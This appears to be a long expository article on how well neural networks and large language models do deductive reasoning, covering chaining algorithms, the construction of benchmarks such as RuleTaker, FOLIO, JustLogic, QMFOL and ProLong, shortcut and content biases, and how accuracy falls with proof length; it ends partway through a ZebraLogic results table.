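# Deductive reasoning in neural networks and large language models

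## Deduction, and what it means to do it reliably

Deduction means deriving new statements from accepted ones by steps that cannot lead from truth to falsehood. Mathematical proofs consist of deduction, and people also use it for more ordinary tasks, such as working out from the text of an insurance policy whether a claim qualifies for a payout. Computer programs have done deduction since the 1950s by following inference rules written by programmers. Neural networks, which get their behaviour from training on examples, began doing it much later and still make mistakes that the older programs do not.

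A small deduction problem can consist of facts, which are statements given as true; rules, which have the form "if these conditions hold, then this holds"; and queries about whether a statement follows from the facts and rules.

- Facts: A; B
- Rule 1: A and B give C
- Rule 2: C gives D
- Rule 3: E gives F
- Queries: D? F?

The letters can stand for any statement. For example, A could be "Ann is frail", B "Ann lives alone", C "Ann qualifies for home care", D "Ann gets a free alarm button", E "Ann served in the army" and F "Ann draws an army pension".

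Forward chaining works from the facts towards the queries. It keeps a list of everything established so far, looks for a rule whose conditions are all on the list, adds that rule's conclusion, and repeats this until no rule adds anything new.

| Step | What happens | Established so far |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The facts go on the list | A, B |
| 1 | Rule 1 applies, since A and B are both there | A, B, C |
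| 2 | Rule 2 applies, since C is now there | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | Rule 3 does not apply, since E is missing; stop | A, B, C, D |

The final list contains D but not F, so the answer to the first query is yes and the answer to the second is no.

Backward chaining starts from the query and keeps a list of goals still to be proved. It replaces a goal with the conditions of a rule whose conclusion is that goal, removes any goal that is a fact, and succeeds when the list is empty.

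| Query | Goals left, line by line |
|---|---|
| D | D; then C (by rule 2); then A, B (by rule 1); then B (A is a fact); then nothing (B is a fact). Yes. |
| F | F; then E (by rule 3); then stuck, since E is not a fact and no rule concludes it. No. |

Backward chaining never examined rule 3 while working on D. Skipping irrelevant rules makes it attractive when there are thousands of rules and one question. But it can loop. If we add a fourth rule, "F gives E", and query F again, a naive program tries to prove F by proving E, and E by proving F, and never stops. Forward chaining on the same rules still halts where it did before.

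F does not follow because there is a possible situation in which A, B, C and D are true, E and F are false, and every fact and rule still holds. (Rule 3 holds there because a rule is broken only when its condition is true and its conclusion is false.) Getting stuck does not by itself show this. The facts and rules are equally consistent with a situation in which Ann did serve and does draw the pension, so "no" here means "not settled by what we have", as Poole and Mackworth (2023) point out in the textbook section *Propositional Definite Clauses*. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, instead built an influential set of test problems on the closed-world assumption, under which a statement with no proof counts as false. That convention is fine for a test, but failing to prove a statement is different from proving it false.

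### Valid steps and sound procedures

An inference is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* gives this example: if we charge high fees, only the rich will enrol; we charge high fees; therefore only the rich will enrol. Someone who rejects the first premise can still accept that the inference is valid, because validity doesn't depend on whether the premises are actually true. One standard way to define the "must" is that there is no counterexample, meaning a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Someone who has only ever seen white swans might conclude that Smoothy, a swan they haven't seen, is white too. That may be a sensible bet, but a black Smoothy would be a counterexample. Logicians call such an inference inductive.

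A procedure strings many inferences together, and for procedures there are two properties to ask about. A sound procedure never derives anything that does not follow from the premises. A complete procedure can derive everything that does. Either is trivial to get on its own: a program that never derives anything is sound, and a program that derives every statement it can write down is complete. (Logic textbooks also use "sound" for an argument that is valid and has true premises. A sound procedure carries no such promise, and from false facts it can derive false conclusions.)

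Forward chaining is both sound and complete, and Poole and Mackworth give a short proof. For soundness, suppose the procedure adds a statement that does not follow from the facts and rules, and consider the first such statement. Then there is a situation in which all the facts and rules hold but this statement is false. The rule that produced it had all its conditions on the list already, and those conditions do follow, so they are true in that situation. The rule therefore has true conditions and a false conclusion there, which contradicts the assumption that all the rules hold. For completeness, consider the situation in which exactly the statements on the list when the procedure stops are true. Every rule holds in it, because the procedure would have kept going if a rule's conditions were on the list and its conclusion was not. Anything that follows from the facts and rules must therefore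 be true in that situation, so it is on the list. Each rule adds its conclusion at most once, so with sensible bookkeeping the running time grows in proportion to the size of the problem.

All this depends on the rules being definite clauses. Each rule has one or more conditions joined by "and", exactly one conclusion, and no negation. A fact is a definite clause with no conditions. Neither "Ann is frail or Ann lives alone" nor "Ann did not serve in the army" is a definite clause. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses only definite clauses because reasoning with "or" and "not" allowed anywhere is NP-complete, which means roughly that nobody knows a method that is fast on every problem.

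Forward chaining is still sound and complete for rules with variables in place of names, but it may never stop when the query does not follow (*Logical Inference*, lecture slides, National University of Singapore, 2005). No procedure can guarantee stopping in all such cases without giving up soundness or completeness. Forward chaining runs forever when the rules keep producing new objects. From "Ann is a person" and "every person's mother is a person", it derives that Ann's mother is a person, then that her grandmother is, and so on.

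Proof depth is the number of rule applications on the longest path from the facts to the conclusion. In the example, A has depth 0, C has depth 1 and D has depth 2. If a statement has several proofs, Clark and colleagues use the depth of the shallowest one. Depth matters because errors compound. If errors are independent, a reasoner that gets each step right 99% of the time gets a 20-step chain entirely right about 82% of the time. At 95% per step, that falls to about 36%. Real errors are not independent, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but they show why a success rate that would be excellent in image recognition is poor in deduction.

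### Whether deduction tells anyone anything new

There is an old complaint that deduction produces nothing new, since D was settled as soon as somebody wrote down A, B and the first two rules. The philosopher Carl Hempel held in 1945 that this is true of all mathematics. On his view, a theorem asserts nothing objectively new compared with the postulates, although it may be psychologically new to us. D'Agostino and Floridi (2008), in *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction*, explain why the idea is plausible. Suppose that the information in a statement is the set of possible situations it rules out. A valid conclusion rules out only situations that the premises already rule out, so by that measure it adds no information. The philosopher Michael Dummett pointed out the absurd consequence that anyone who accepted the axioms of a theory would thereby know all its theorems, and doing mathematics would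 only be a matter of writing them down.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, accept the complaint only in its narrow technical sense. Their best example is Fermat's last theorem. Before Andrew Wiles published his proof in 1995, mathematicians suspected that the theorem was true but did not know it. The axioms had not changed, but Wiles's deductions supplied a justification for believing the theorem, an explanation of why it holds, and a connection to elliptic curves and modular forms that nobody could have seen just by looking at the axioms.

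This reply seems right. The premises fix the conclusion, but a reasoner still has to work to get from one to the other. For logics with "or" and "not", that work is probably infeasible in the worst case, so it is odd to say that anyone who has the premises already has the conclusion. For definite clauses the work takes little computation, so D is new only in the modest sense that somebody had to take two steps to reach it. Even deduction this easy yields a lot in practice. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) points out that a few general rules, including rules the reasoner has never met before, give a vast number of specific conclusions. One bad step can spoil many of those conclusions.

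### Why anyone would want to learn it

A hand-built program gets the example right every time because each step only checks whether a rule's conditions are on the list. The outcome does not depend on what the letters mean, how many irrelevant rules surround the relevant ones, or whether the programmer anticipated a problem like this one. As long as the program has no bugs, the soundness proof covers every input.

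The difficulty is that facts and rules arrive in ordinary language, and forward chaining cannot begin until somebody has translated them into formal statements. Clark and colleagues call this a major obstacle to a line of research that goes back to John McCarthy's Advice Taker of 1959, a proposal for a program that would reason from explicit general knowledge. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, illustrate the translation problem with the sentences "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother". The grammar is the same, but the first means that all Swedes share one king, and the second does not mean that they all share one mother. People pick the right reading because they know about monarchies and families. Many everyday rules also hold only by default. Even the rule that each person has a mother who is a different, older person must have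 exceptions, or there would already have been infinitely many people.

One answer is to write down all the background knowledge. Cyc, the system that Lenat and Marcus describe, combines a large stock of hand-curated knowledge with a program that deduces its consequences, and it can show the full line of reasoning behind an answer. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that a formal language rich enough to express anything one can say in English makes the program much too slow, but they report that Cyc has ways around this. György and colleagues are less hopeful about explicit encoding, which they think quickly becomes cumbersome and leaves systems brittle. They observe that one would like a system to conclude "my house has windows" from "all buildings have windows" without anybody having to add that a house is a building. Without that premise, forward chaining would get stuck, as it did at E.

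However, the inference about the house is valid only once somebody supplies the missing premise. A learned system that supplies such premises is useful when they are true, but it is unsound if it fills the gaps with whatever usually goes together. György and colleagues concede that it is hard to determine when an unstated rule applies. Alternatively, a network could do only the translating and leave the inference to a solver, which is a hand-built deduction program.

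The learned systems discussed here are mostly transformers. A transformer is a neural network, a function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. It takes in text as a sequence of words or word pieces and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which updates the representation of every word based on other words. A large language model is usually a transformer that developers have trained to predict the next word. They adjust its weights over an enormous body of text so that it gives more probability to the word that actually comes next. This objective does not measure whether an argument is valid. Recent models also write intermediate steps before the answer, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. For the small problem above, a good trace would read much like one of the two tables.

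This kind of training can be expected to give good results only on average, and only on problems similar to the training problems, so test results depend on how the test problems are chosen. An in-distribution test draws its problems in the same way as the training problems, and an out-of-distribution test draws them in a different way. Zhang and colleagues trained BERT, an early transformer, on definite-clause problems that they made by choosing the answers first and then finding facts and rules to fit. BERT scored 99.9% on new definite-clause problems of depth 2 made in the same way, but only 53% on those made by choosing the facts and rules first and then computing the answers. Forward chaining solves both sets of problems, so BERT had not learned it.

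BERT is a small model by current standards, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou note that some language models now surpass human performance on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematical problems. But language models are still unreliable at simple deduction. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) gave eight leading models definite-clause problems written in Prolog, a programming language whose interpreter works by backward chaining. The interpreter solves the largest of them in half a second. GPT-5.5, the best of the eight models, was right 67% of the time at depth 20, where guessing would score 50%.

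A right answer also did not guarantee right reasoning. At depth 22, GPT-5.5 correctly judged 84 queries to be unprovable, but in its account of its reasoning it identified the missing fact for only 34 of them. The true number may be somewhat higher, because OpenAI releases only a summary of the reasoning trace, and 14 of the 84 answers came with no reasoning. Still, neither a high score on familiar problems nor a correct verdict on a hard one is enough to show that a model is following the rules. György and colleagues would hold a learner to a much stricter standard, exact learning, which requires correctness on every well-formed input. Can a network learn to deduce soundly, as forward chaining does, and how would we know if it had?

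## How tests of deduction are built

Researchers usually test deduction by giving a model problems whose answers a program has already worked out. In most test sets a program also generates the problems, because writing them by hand is slow and people make logical mistakes. Clark and colleagues built one such test set, RuleTaker, in 2020, and many later generators use variations of its method.

The RuleTaker generator picks a few names and properties at random and combines them into at most 16 facts and 9 rules. One published problem includes the fact "Bob is big" and the rules "Big people are rough" and "All rough people are green". The generator then runs forward chaining and records the proofs, which show what statements follow and at what depth. For example, "Bob is green" is true at depth 2. The generator discards the problem if the rules lead to a contradiction, or if no conclusion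 is deep enough for the test set it is making.

To create questions at each depth, the generator takes a provable statement, whose answer is "true", and the negation of a provable statement, whose answer is "false". It then adds an equal number of unprovable statements, which also count as false under the closed-world assumption. Three in four answers would then be "false", and a model could score 75% by always answering "false". To balance the labels, the generator negates half of the unprovable statements, which changes their answers to "true".

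Finally, templates turn the logic into sentences such as "If someone is young and round then they are kind." A finished problem has 15 to 20 sentences, and a proof typically needs between one and six of them. The irrelevant sentences don't have to be added separately, because most randomly chosen facts and rules have no bearing on the question.

Other generators work backward. In *LogiNumSynth*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) pick the question first and invent a rule that would answer it. They then supply that rule's conditions, either as facts or as conclusions of further rules, until the proof is deep enough. Finally, they add irrelevant facts and rules after checking that these do not conflict with the rest. This gives firm control over depth, but any method of construction can leave patterns in the problems that a model learns instead of the rules. The standard example is BERT's failure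 on SimpleLogic, the definite-clause problems of Zhang and colleagues.

### RuleTaker as evidence that deduction can be learned

Clark and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on RuleTaker questions. The model read the facts, the rules and one statement, then classified the statement as true or false without writing any steps. It was right 99% of the time on new problems from the same generator. A model trained only on problems of depth 3 or less was right 98.8% of the time at depth 4 and 97.6% at depth 5. It also answered all 40 questions correctly on a classic puzzle about which birds can fly, though most of the puzzle's vocabulary was new to it.

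This looked like good evidence that a network can learn to deduce. The model could not have memorised the answers, because the test problems were not in its training set. It also handled longer chains than it had seen in training, so it had apparently learned something more general than a fixed number of steps. Clark and colleagues claimed only that the model imitates a formal reasoner's answers, and left open whether it reasons.

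Other results in the same paper fit less well, with models making errors after changes that forward chaining would handle correctly. When Clark and colleagues deleted a sentence that a proof depended on, the answer should always have changed from true to false, but it did so only 81% of the time. A model trained only on depths up to 2 scored 71% at depth 3 and 37% at depth 5. When crowdworkers reworded the sentences, the best model scored 67%, and accuracy reached 99% only after training on reworded sentences. On the most complex of four sets of rules about an electrical circuit, the model trained on the deepest proofs scored 77%, while one trained on nothing beyond single-step proofs scored 97.5%. Clark and colleagues traced this difference to a kind of question that their generator rarely produces.

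### ProofWriter, PrOntoQA and FOLIO

ProofWriter appeared later in 2020 and keeps RuleTaker's artificial facts and rules. *LogicTrack* (2026) describes it as a set of questions with proofs at different depths, so researchers can compare a model's argument with a correct one. *QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that ProofWriter comes in two versions. One keeps the closed-world assumption, and the other adds "unknown" as a third answer for statements that the facts and rules neither prove nor disprove.

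PrOntoQA, from 2022, sets each problem in a small invented world. A later extension uses sentences such as "Every lempus is a lorpus", about which no model has any useful background knowledge. Saparov and He, who created PrOntoQA, found that language models of the time could take single steps correctly but struggled when they had to explore several valid paths, as Hua, Zhu and colleagues (2025) recount in *Disentangling Logic*. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) reports that the released PrOntoQA problems stop at four or five steps, and that the generator cannot make longer ones because it has only 17 concept names.

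FOLIO, also from 2022, uses natural English instead of automatically generated text. *Logical Phase Transitions* (2026) describes it as a set of problems curated by experts, with translations into first-order logic, a formal language that can express "every" and "some". An inference engine checks the translations. *JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts 4,351 different words in FOLIO and 101 in ProofWriter, but it finds only 76 different argument structures in FOLIO, whereas a generator can produce as many as needed.

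### How a score can mislead

When a test is written in natural English, a model may already know the answer instead of deducing it from the premises. Chen and colleagues measured this by giving GPT-4 only the question and the answer options, without the premises, and telling it to use what it knew. If knowledge was no help, its accuracy should have been close to chance.

| Test | Accuracy without premises | Chance |
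|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0 | 52.1% | 25.0% |
| FOLIO | 40.0% | 33.3% |
| ProofWriter | 37.0% | 33.3% |
| JustLogic | 33.7% | 33.3% |

LogiQA 2.0, which consists of questions from the Chinese civil service exam, scores poorly on this measure. FOLIO scores better, but one of its questions is about whether the United States won the most medals at the last summer Olympics, which can be answered without premises. JustLogic, which Chen and colleagues built in response, inserts real sentences from a large database at random into logical forms, so the correct answer to a problem can be that "doors are solids" is false. Its near-perfect figure in the table is slightly too favorable because the prompt told GPT-4 to expect roughly equal numbers of each answer. Without that hint, the gap from chance was 2.7 points for JustLogic and 9.6 for FOLIO.

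Guessing is simpler to allow for, since chance accuracy is 50% with two balanced labels and 33.3% with three. But an overall score can hide a bias toward one label. GPT-4o-mini scored 52% on JustLogic when it wrote out its steps. It answered "uncertain" 68% of the time, so it got 94% of the uncertain items right but only 25% of the true ones. Reporting accuracy for each label reveals this bias.

Statistical shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the right answer without following the rules, are much harder to exclude. JustLogic has a serious one because its generator took the "uncertain" statements from outside the argument, so they usually don't appear among the premises, whereas the true and false ones do. Chen and colleagues wrote a simple program that checks whether a statement appears in the premises, then looks for negating phrases to separate true from false. It does no deduction,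 yet it scores 71.8% from the text alone, or 79.6% with access to the generator's list of symbols. The second figure is higher than the scores of seven of the ten models they tested. They then rescored the models and the human participants on only the items the program gets wrong. GPT-5.5 fell from 88.8% to 83.2% and DeepSeek R1 from 80.9% to 66.2%, while the human participants rose from 73.0% to 77.8%. So little of GPT-5.5's score comes from the shortcut, but the weaker models' overall scores are hard to trust as measures of deduction.

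A test can also be easier than it looks because its proofs are shallow. Zheng and colleagues list a maximum depth of 5 for ProofWriter and 7 for FOLIO. Generators can produce deeper proofs, but the sizes reported for them aren't always depths. JustLogic's "proof size" counts all inferences, including those on separate branches. Only 21 of its 1,000 problems of size 7 contain a chain of seven steps, and the longest chain in each problem averages 4.67 steps.

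Tests also differ in the range of argument forms they use. Those built from definite clauses use only one kind of step, from a rule's conditions to its conclusion, while JustLogic mixes seven kinds. One is modus tollens, which infers that a rule's conditions are not met because its conclusion is false. For example, if everyone who served in the army draws a pension, and Ann doesn't draw one, then Ann did not serve. Among problems of equal size, accuracy was on average 8 points lower on those that included modus tollens and 10 points lower on those that included reductio ad absurdum, which rejects an assumption because it leads to both a statement and its negation. Accuracy was 6 points higher on problems with the ordinary forward step, so a test that contains only that step will overstate how well a model deduces.

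Finally, test problems and their answers can end up in a model's training data once they are on the internet, and the model may then recall the answers. A fixed, hand-written set like FOLIO has little protection against this, while a generator can produce a fresh test set at any time. Chen and colleagues concede that anyone could still train a model on the public generator's output. Fresh problems would then be new but drawn from the same distribution as the training data, which is the situation in which BERT looked so good. Fresh problems also can't show whether a right answer rests on a wrong argument, so some tests, such as ProofGrid, grade the proof.

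### Believable conclusions

Leaving out the premises shows whether knowledge can replace deduction, but knowledge can also interfere with deduction when the premises are given. For example, "all students read" and "some people who read write essays" do not imply that some students write essays, because the essay writers might all be non-students. Many people accept this argument anyway, but they are much less likely to accept it when "are professors" replaces "write essays". Psychologists call this a content effect. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) describes a classic experiment in which people accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time if the conclusion was believable. Lampinen and colleagues found the same bias in every language model they tested.

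Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured the effect in more recent models. They made 1,280 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion about categories such as dogs and labradors, and asked whether each was valid. These are the accuracies of Qwen2.5-32B on the part of the data that they kept for testing:

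| Argument | Conclusion | Answer only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | True in reality | 100% | 99% |
| Valid | False in reality | 61% | 93% |
| Invalid | True in reality | 68% | 87% |
| Invalid | False in reality | 98% | 100% |

When the model answered directly, it was about 35 points more accurate if the facts agreed with the logic. Writing out its steps cut the gap to under 10 points. For Qwen3-14B, a newer model trained on long reasoning traces, the same change cut the gap from 21 points to about 1.

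Bertolazzi and colleagues count "all canines are cats, all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats" as valid, although some of their labels, including this one, assume that the subject of the premises exists. Here, there must be at least one canine. They make the same assumption when they count "all labradors are canines, all labradors are dogs, so some dogs are canines" as valid, and the two arguments have the same form. The assumption therefore can't explain why the model accepts every valid argument with a true conclusion but rejects many with a false one.

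To find the cause, they also compared a model's average internal activity when it judged arguments valid and when it judged them invalid, and did the same for statements it judged true and false. The two differences were similar, and adding the true-false difference to the model's activity could flip its judgment of validity. So the model seems to represent "valid" and "true" in overlapping ways, which is a deeper problem than misreading the question.

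Some test designers now penalise the bias directly. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition with 960 syllogisms, balanced by validity and believability, in which a larger content effect lowers a system's score. Others present the same logic in different wordings. Hua and colleagues used bare letters and twelve everyday subjects, and found that stronger models tended to do better on the letters while smaller ones relied on the context.

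### Controlling difficulty with QMFOL

Most generators make problems harder in several ways at once. Zheng and colleagues built QMFOL, which came out in June 2026, to vary one kind of difficulty at a time. Its statements use "every" and "some", but they mention only properties of single things ("is frail") and never relations between things ("is the mother of"). Applied to the home-care example, the generator would start with a chain of rules whose length is the depth:

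- Everyone who is frail qualifies for home care.
- Everyone who qualifies for home care gets an alarm button.

To add width, it picks a rule at random and attaches either an extra condition with "and" or an alternative conclusion with "or". Two additions might give:

- Everyone who is frail and lives alone qualifies for home care.
- Everyone who qualifies for home care gets an alarm button or a daily visit.

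Together these rules imply that everyone who is frail and lives alone gets an alarm button or a daily visit. The generator uses this implied rule to make questions with all three answers. The rule itself is true, and "Somebody who is frail and lives alone gets neither" is false. If Ann is frail and lives alone, "Ann gets an alarm button" is unknown, because she may get the daily visit instead. Because of the "or", these problems can't be expressed with definite clauses alone.

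A language model then turns the formulas into English. This is risky, since a mistranslation could change the correct answer. So a language model also translates the English back into logic, and a theorem prover checks that the answer is still the same. A garbled problem could keep its answer by luck, but Zheng and colleagues read 50 problems by hand and found no inconsistencies. (Templates are safer but not infallible. When Chen and colleagues recomputed every answer in JustLogic, 28 of the 7,000 labels disagreed with the result.)

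The finished benchmark has 2,880 problems, with depth and width each running from 5 to 20. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99.0% of them, and GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort solved 97.4%. The accuracy of both models stayed steady as depth and width grew. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80.0%. With its reasoning mode off, GPT-5.4 scored 60.3%. It labelled 12% of the false conclusions as false and nearly all the rest as unknown. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models tend to work forward from the premises, which leads directly to a true conclusion but not to the contradiction that shows a conclusion is false.

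Irrelevant rules made some models much less accurate. Adding twenty of them lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 76.7% to 50.4%. To check whether the added length caused the drop, Zheng and colleagues added a similar amount of meaningless filler instead, and accuracy barely changed (75.7%). The drop came from the rules' apparent relevance.

Scores also varied by subject, even where the logic was identical. DeepSeek-V3.2 in reasoning mode scored 96.7% on problems about universities and 77.9% on problems about mathematics. One mathematics problem had the premise that every natural number is a multiple of 2, and the conclusion that no natural number is a Mersenne number. The intended answer was "unknown". DeepSeek used the fact that Mersenne numbers have the form 2ⁿ − 1, which makes them odd, and answered "true". But the premise contradicts ordinary arithmetic, so if we allow arithmetic as well,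 every conclusion follows, including the opposite one.

### Which tests models have outgrown

*Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) evaluated five recent models, mostly small and cheap, on several of the older tests in November 2026. The first four rows below give the models' scores when they wrote out their reasoning and had no outside help. For ProverQA, a newer synthetic set, the paper used the hard portion, which has proofs of six to nine steps.

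| Test | Accuracy in 2026 |
|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 98–100%, mean 99.5% |
| ProofWriter | 73–96%, mean 87.0% |
| FOLIO | 76–85%, mean 80.9% |
| ProverQA (hard) | 59–72%, mean 65.0% |
| JustLogic | 88.8% (GPT-5.5) |
| QMFOLBench | 99.0% (Gemini 3.1 Pro), 97.4% (GPT-5.4) |

The original PrOntoQA is no longer useful as a test. ProofWriter is probably close to that point for the strongest models, since GPT-5 Nano already scores 96%. FOLIO is harder to judge. When Canoğlu and Qara let five models use a theorem prover, all of them scored between 87% and 89%. Scores this close together may mean that some of the items they missed are ambiguous or mislabelled. The best models can still improve on JustLogic. They had almost no room to improve on QMFOL's benchmark when it came out, although its generator can make harder problems.

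That last result is surprising because GPT-5.5 scored only 67% on Prolog problems of depth 20, and QMFOL's problems also go to depth 20. The two tests differ in many ways, but QMFOL's irrelevant rules may be part of the explanation. Each one introduces at least one property that appears nowhere else in the problem, so a model that follows it by mistake reaches a dead end after one step. Irrelevant rules that led on for many steps would be much harder to rule out at the same depth.

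## What happens to accuracy as proofs get longer

The earlier figures for 20-step chains come from the formula pⁿ, the probability that a reasoner gets all n steps right if it gets each step right with probability p and its errors are independent.

| Accuracy per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to show that a model can take ln(s)/ln(p) steps before its chance of having made no mistake drops to s. For a 50% chance, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore makes the proof a model can complete with the same chance of success about ten times as long, even though single-step accuracy rises by less than one percentage point.

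The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, that errors are independent, and that the reasoner never corrects a mistake. Real models can violate all of these assumptions, and some violations raise accuracy above what the formula predicts while others lower it.

Accuracy can fall as a task goes on. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. Qwen3-32B was almost always right on the first word, but within 15 words it had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. This was partly because mistakes led to more mistakes. The more wrong totals the researchers put into the record of earlier turns, the lower the accuracy was on the 100th turn. Qwen3 models that write a reasoning trace before each answer did not show this effect. Reasoning models could also add many more numbers in a single turn.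 GPT-5, the best of them, added 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, which corresponds to about one error per 10,000 numbers.

Mistakes matter less if the model catches them, and *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) points out that language models routinely revise earlier parts of an answer as they write. It also argues that most tokens (the words and word pieces a model reads and writes) are easy to get right because grammar and context leave little choice. If so, the exponent should mainly count the few tokens where an error is likely. In a proof, for example, choosing the next rule is harder than copying it out.

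Errors can also cluster in the same proofs. If a model gets 99% of the steps right in a set of 20-step proofs and its errors are independent, 82% of the proofs are correct, but if the errors all fall in the same 1% of proofs, 99% are correct. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap on software tasks in *APIFlow-Bench*. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of single subtasks, so with independent errors it would complete 35% of chains of 20, but it completed 72.7%. Some of the gap comes from lenient grading, since the test checks only those earlier subtasks that later ones depend on. Actual accuracy can therefore be above or below pⁿ, but the formula still gives a sense of scale, as long as n is the right number.

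### Depth and the number of steps

For a proof, n is the number of steps, not the depth, and the two can be very different. Adding up 2,176 numbers takes 2,175 additions, but they can be done in 12 rounds by adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the totals in pairs, and so on. Similarly, if every rule in a proof has two conditions and each condition needs its own rule, the number of rule applications roughly doubles with each level. A proof of depth 20 can take anywhere from 20 rule applications to more than a million.

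### ProLong

GPT-5.5 scored 67% at depth 20 on ProLong, a set of Prolog problems that Al-Negheimish and colleagues published in October 2026. A typical rule is "p(X,Y) :- q(Y,X), s(X)", which means that p(X,Y) is true whenever q(Y,X) and s(X) are both true.

The generator starts with a statement that should be provable, such as p(o1,o2), and invents a rule that concludes it, usually with about two conditions. It then repeats the process with each condition as the new conclusion. At least one branch runs to the full depth, while the others can stop earlier. The generator adds a fact wherever a branch stops. Each relation or property has at most one rule that concludes it, so a reasoner never has to choose between rules or backtrack from a wrong choice. The rules contain no negation, and none leads back to itself, so backward chaining cannot loop.

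To make an unprovable query, the generator copies the facts for different objects and changes one of them so that the proof fails. It then shuffles all the rules and facts. There are 100 programs at each even depth from 0 to 22, each with one provable and one unprovable query, for a total of 2,400 problems. The median length grows from 133 tokens at depth 0 to about 62,000 at depth 22.

The proofs are large trees, although Al-Negheimish and colleagues describe them as simple chains. The median program at depth 20 has 1,820 rules and 4,855 facts. Proving the provable query takes all the rules and about half the facts, or roughly 4,250 steps. If its errors were independent, a reasoner that got 99.9% of these steps right would complete only about 1.4% of the proofs. To have an even chance of completing a proof, it would need an error rate of about one in 6,000. A depth-20 problem in QMFOL has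 a chain of 20 rules with at most 20 additions. This difference in size probably explains more of the gap between GPT-5.5's ProLong score and the best QMFOL scores than the dead ends in QMFOL do.

All eight models were close to perfect on shallow problems, but most approached chance beyond depth 10. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate until depth 16. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate as GPT-5.5 through depth 12, but its accuracy dropped sharply between depths 14 and 16 and was near chance at depth 22.

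Most of the errors came from answering "unprovable" to provable queries. Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave that answer more often as the programs grew, whether or not it was correct. At depth 22, DeepSeek gave it for 97 of the 100 provable queries. Al-Negheimish and colleagues suggest that the models are effectively giving up, but ordinary oversights would produce the same pattern. A provable query at this depth depends on more than 5,000 steps, and a model that overlooks one fact will conclude that the query is unprovable. On an unprovable query, the same oversight still leads to the correct answer.

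The reasoning traces fit this explanation. When GPT-5.5 rejected provable queries, it began the proof correctly and then reported that some fact or rule was missing when it was in the program. Its 84 correct "unprovable" answers at depth 22 break down as follows:

| Reason given | Answers |
|---|---|
| The fact that was really missing | 34 |
| Something that was in fact provable | 21 |
| A vague or incomplete argument | 15 |
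| None | 14 |

DeepSeek identified the missing fact in only 11% of its 91 correct "unprovable" answers. (GPT-5.5 did the sorting, and the researchers checked a tenth of it by hand.)

Deeper proofs in ProLong come with longer programs, so the main results don't show whether models struggle with the deduction or with finding things in a long text. To separate the two, Al-Negheimish and colleagues generated 50 programs of depth 10 and asked about statements at several depths within each one. In the home-care example, this would mean asking about A, C and D while showing all the facts and rules each time. The table gives the average accuracy of four open models.

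| Depth of query | Accuracy, program grows with depth | Median tokens | Accuracy, shared program | Median tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 133 | 85.5% | 2,604 |
| 2 | 99.1% | 197 | 83.3% | 2,604 |
| 4 | 97.8% | 351 | 77.3% | 2,604 |
| 6 | 89.5% | 690 | 76.5% | 2,604 |
| 8 | 84.3% | 1,329 | 74.7% | 2,604 |
| 10 | 69.8% | 2,543 | 68.3% | 2,604 |

At depth 0 the model only has to check whether a statement is among the facts, yet the longer text lowers accuracy by almost 14 points. With the length held fixed, going from depth 0 to depth 10 lowers it by another 17 points. A regression on the shared-program results found that text length and depth had significant effects of similar size. The experiment separates the amount of deduction from the length of the text, but deeper queries in these programs also take more steps, so it can't show whether 95 rules in a single chain would be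 harder than 95 rules in a tree of depth 10.

Some models have trouble even when a proof has only a few steps. *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (2026) tested models on questions that require applying several rules in sequence, chosen from a set of 100. GPT-5.5 scored 73% with two rules, 33% with three and 31% with four. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 52% with two rules, 97.5% with three and 62.5% with four, so something other than the number of rules must matter a lot on this test.

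### Puzzles that require search

ProLong never offers a choice of rules, so it leaves out a common source of difficulty. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 logic grid puzzles that often require search. Each puzzle has N houses in a row and M attributes, such as the occupant's name and favourite drink. The solver has to work out each house's attributes from clues like "The person who likes milk is Eric". The values of one attribute can be assigned to the houses in N! ways, so there are (N!)ᴹ possible grids. That is 216 for three houses and three attributes, and about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ for six and six. Forward chaining is enough for the easiest puzzles. In harder ones, the solver may have to assume something, follow it to a contradiction, and back up.

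| Model | Under 10³ grids | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | Over 10¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4% | 95.7% | 73.5% | 28.5% |
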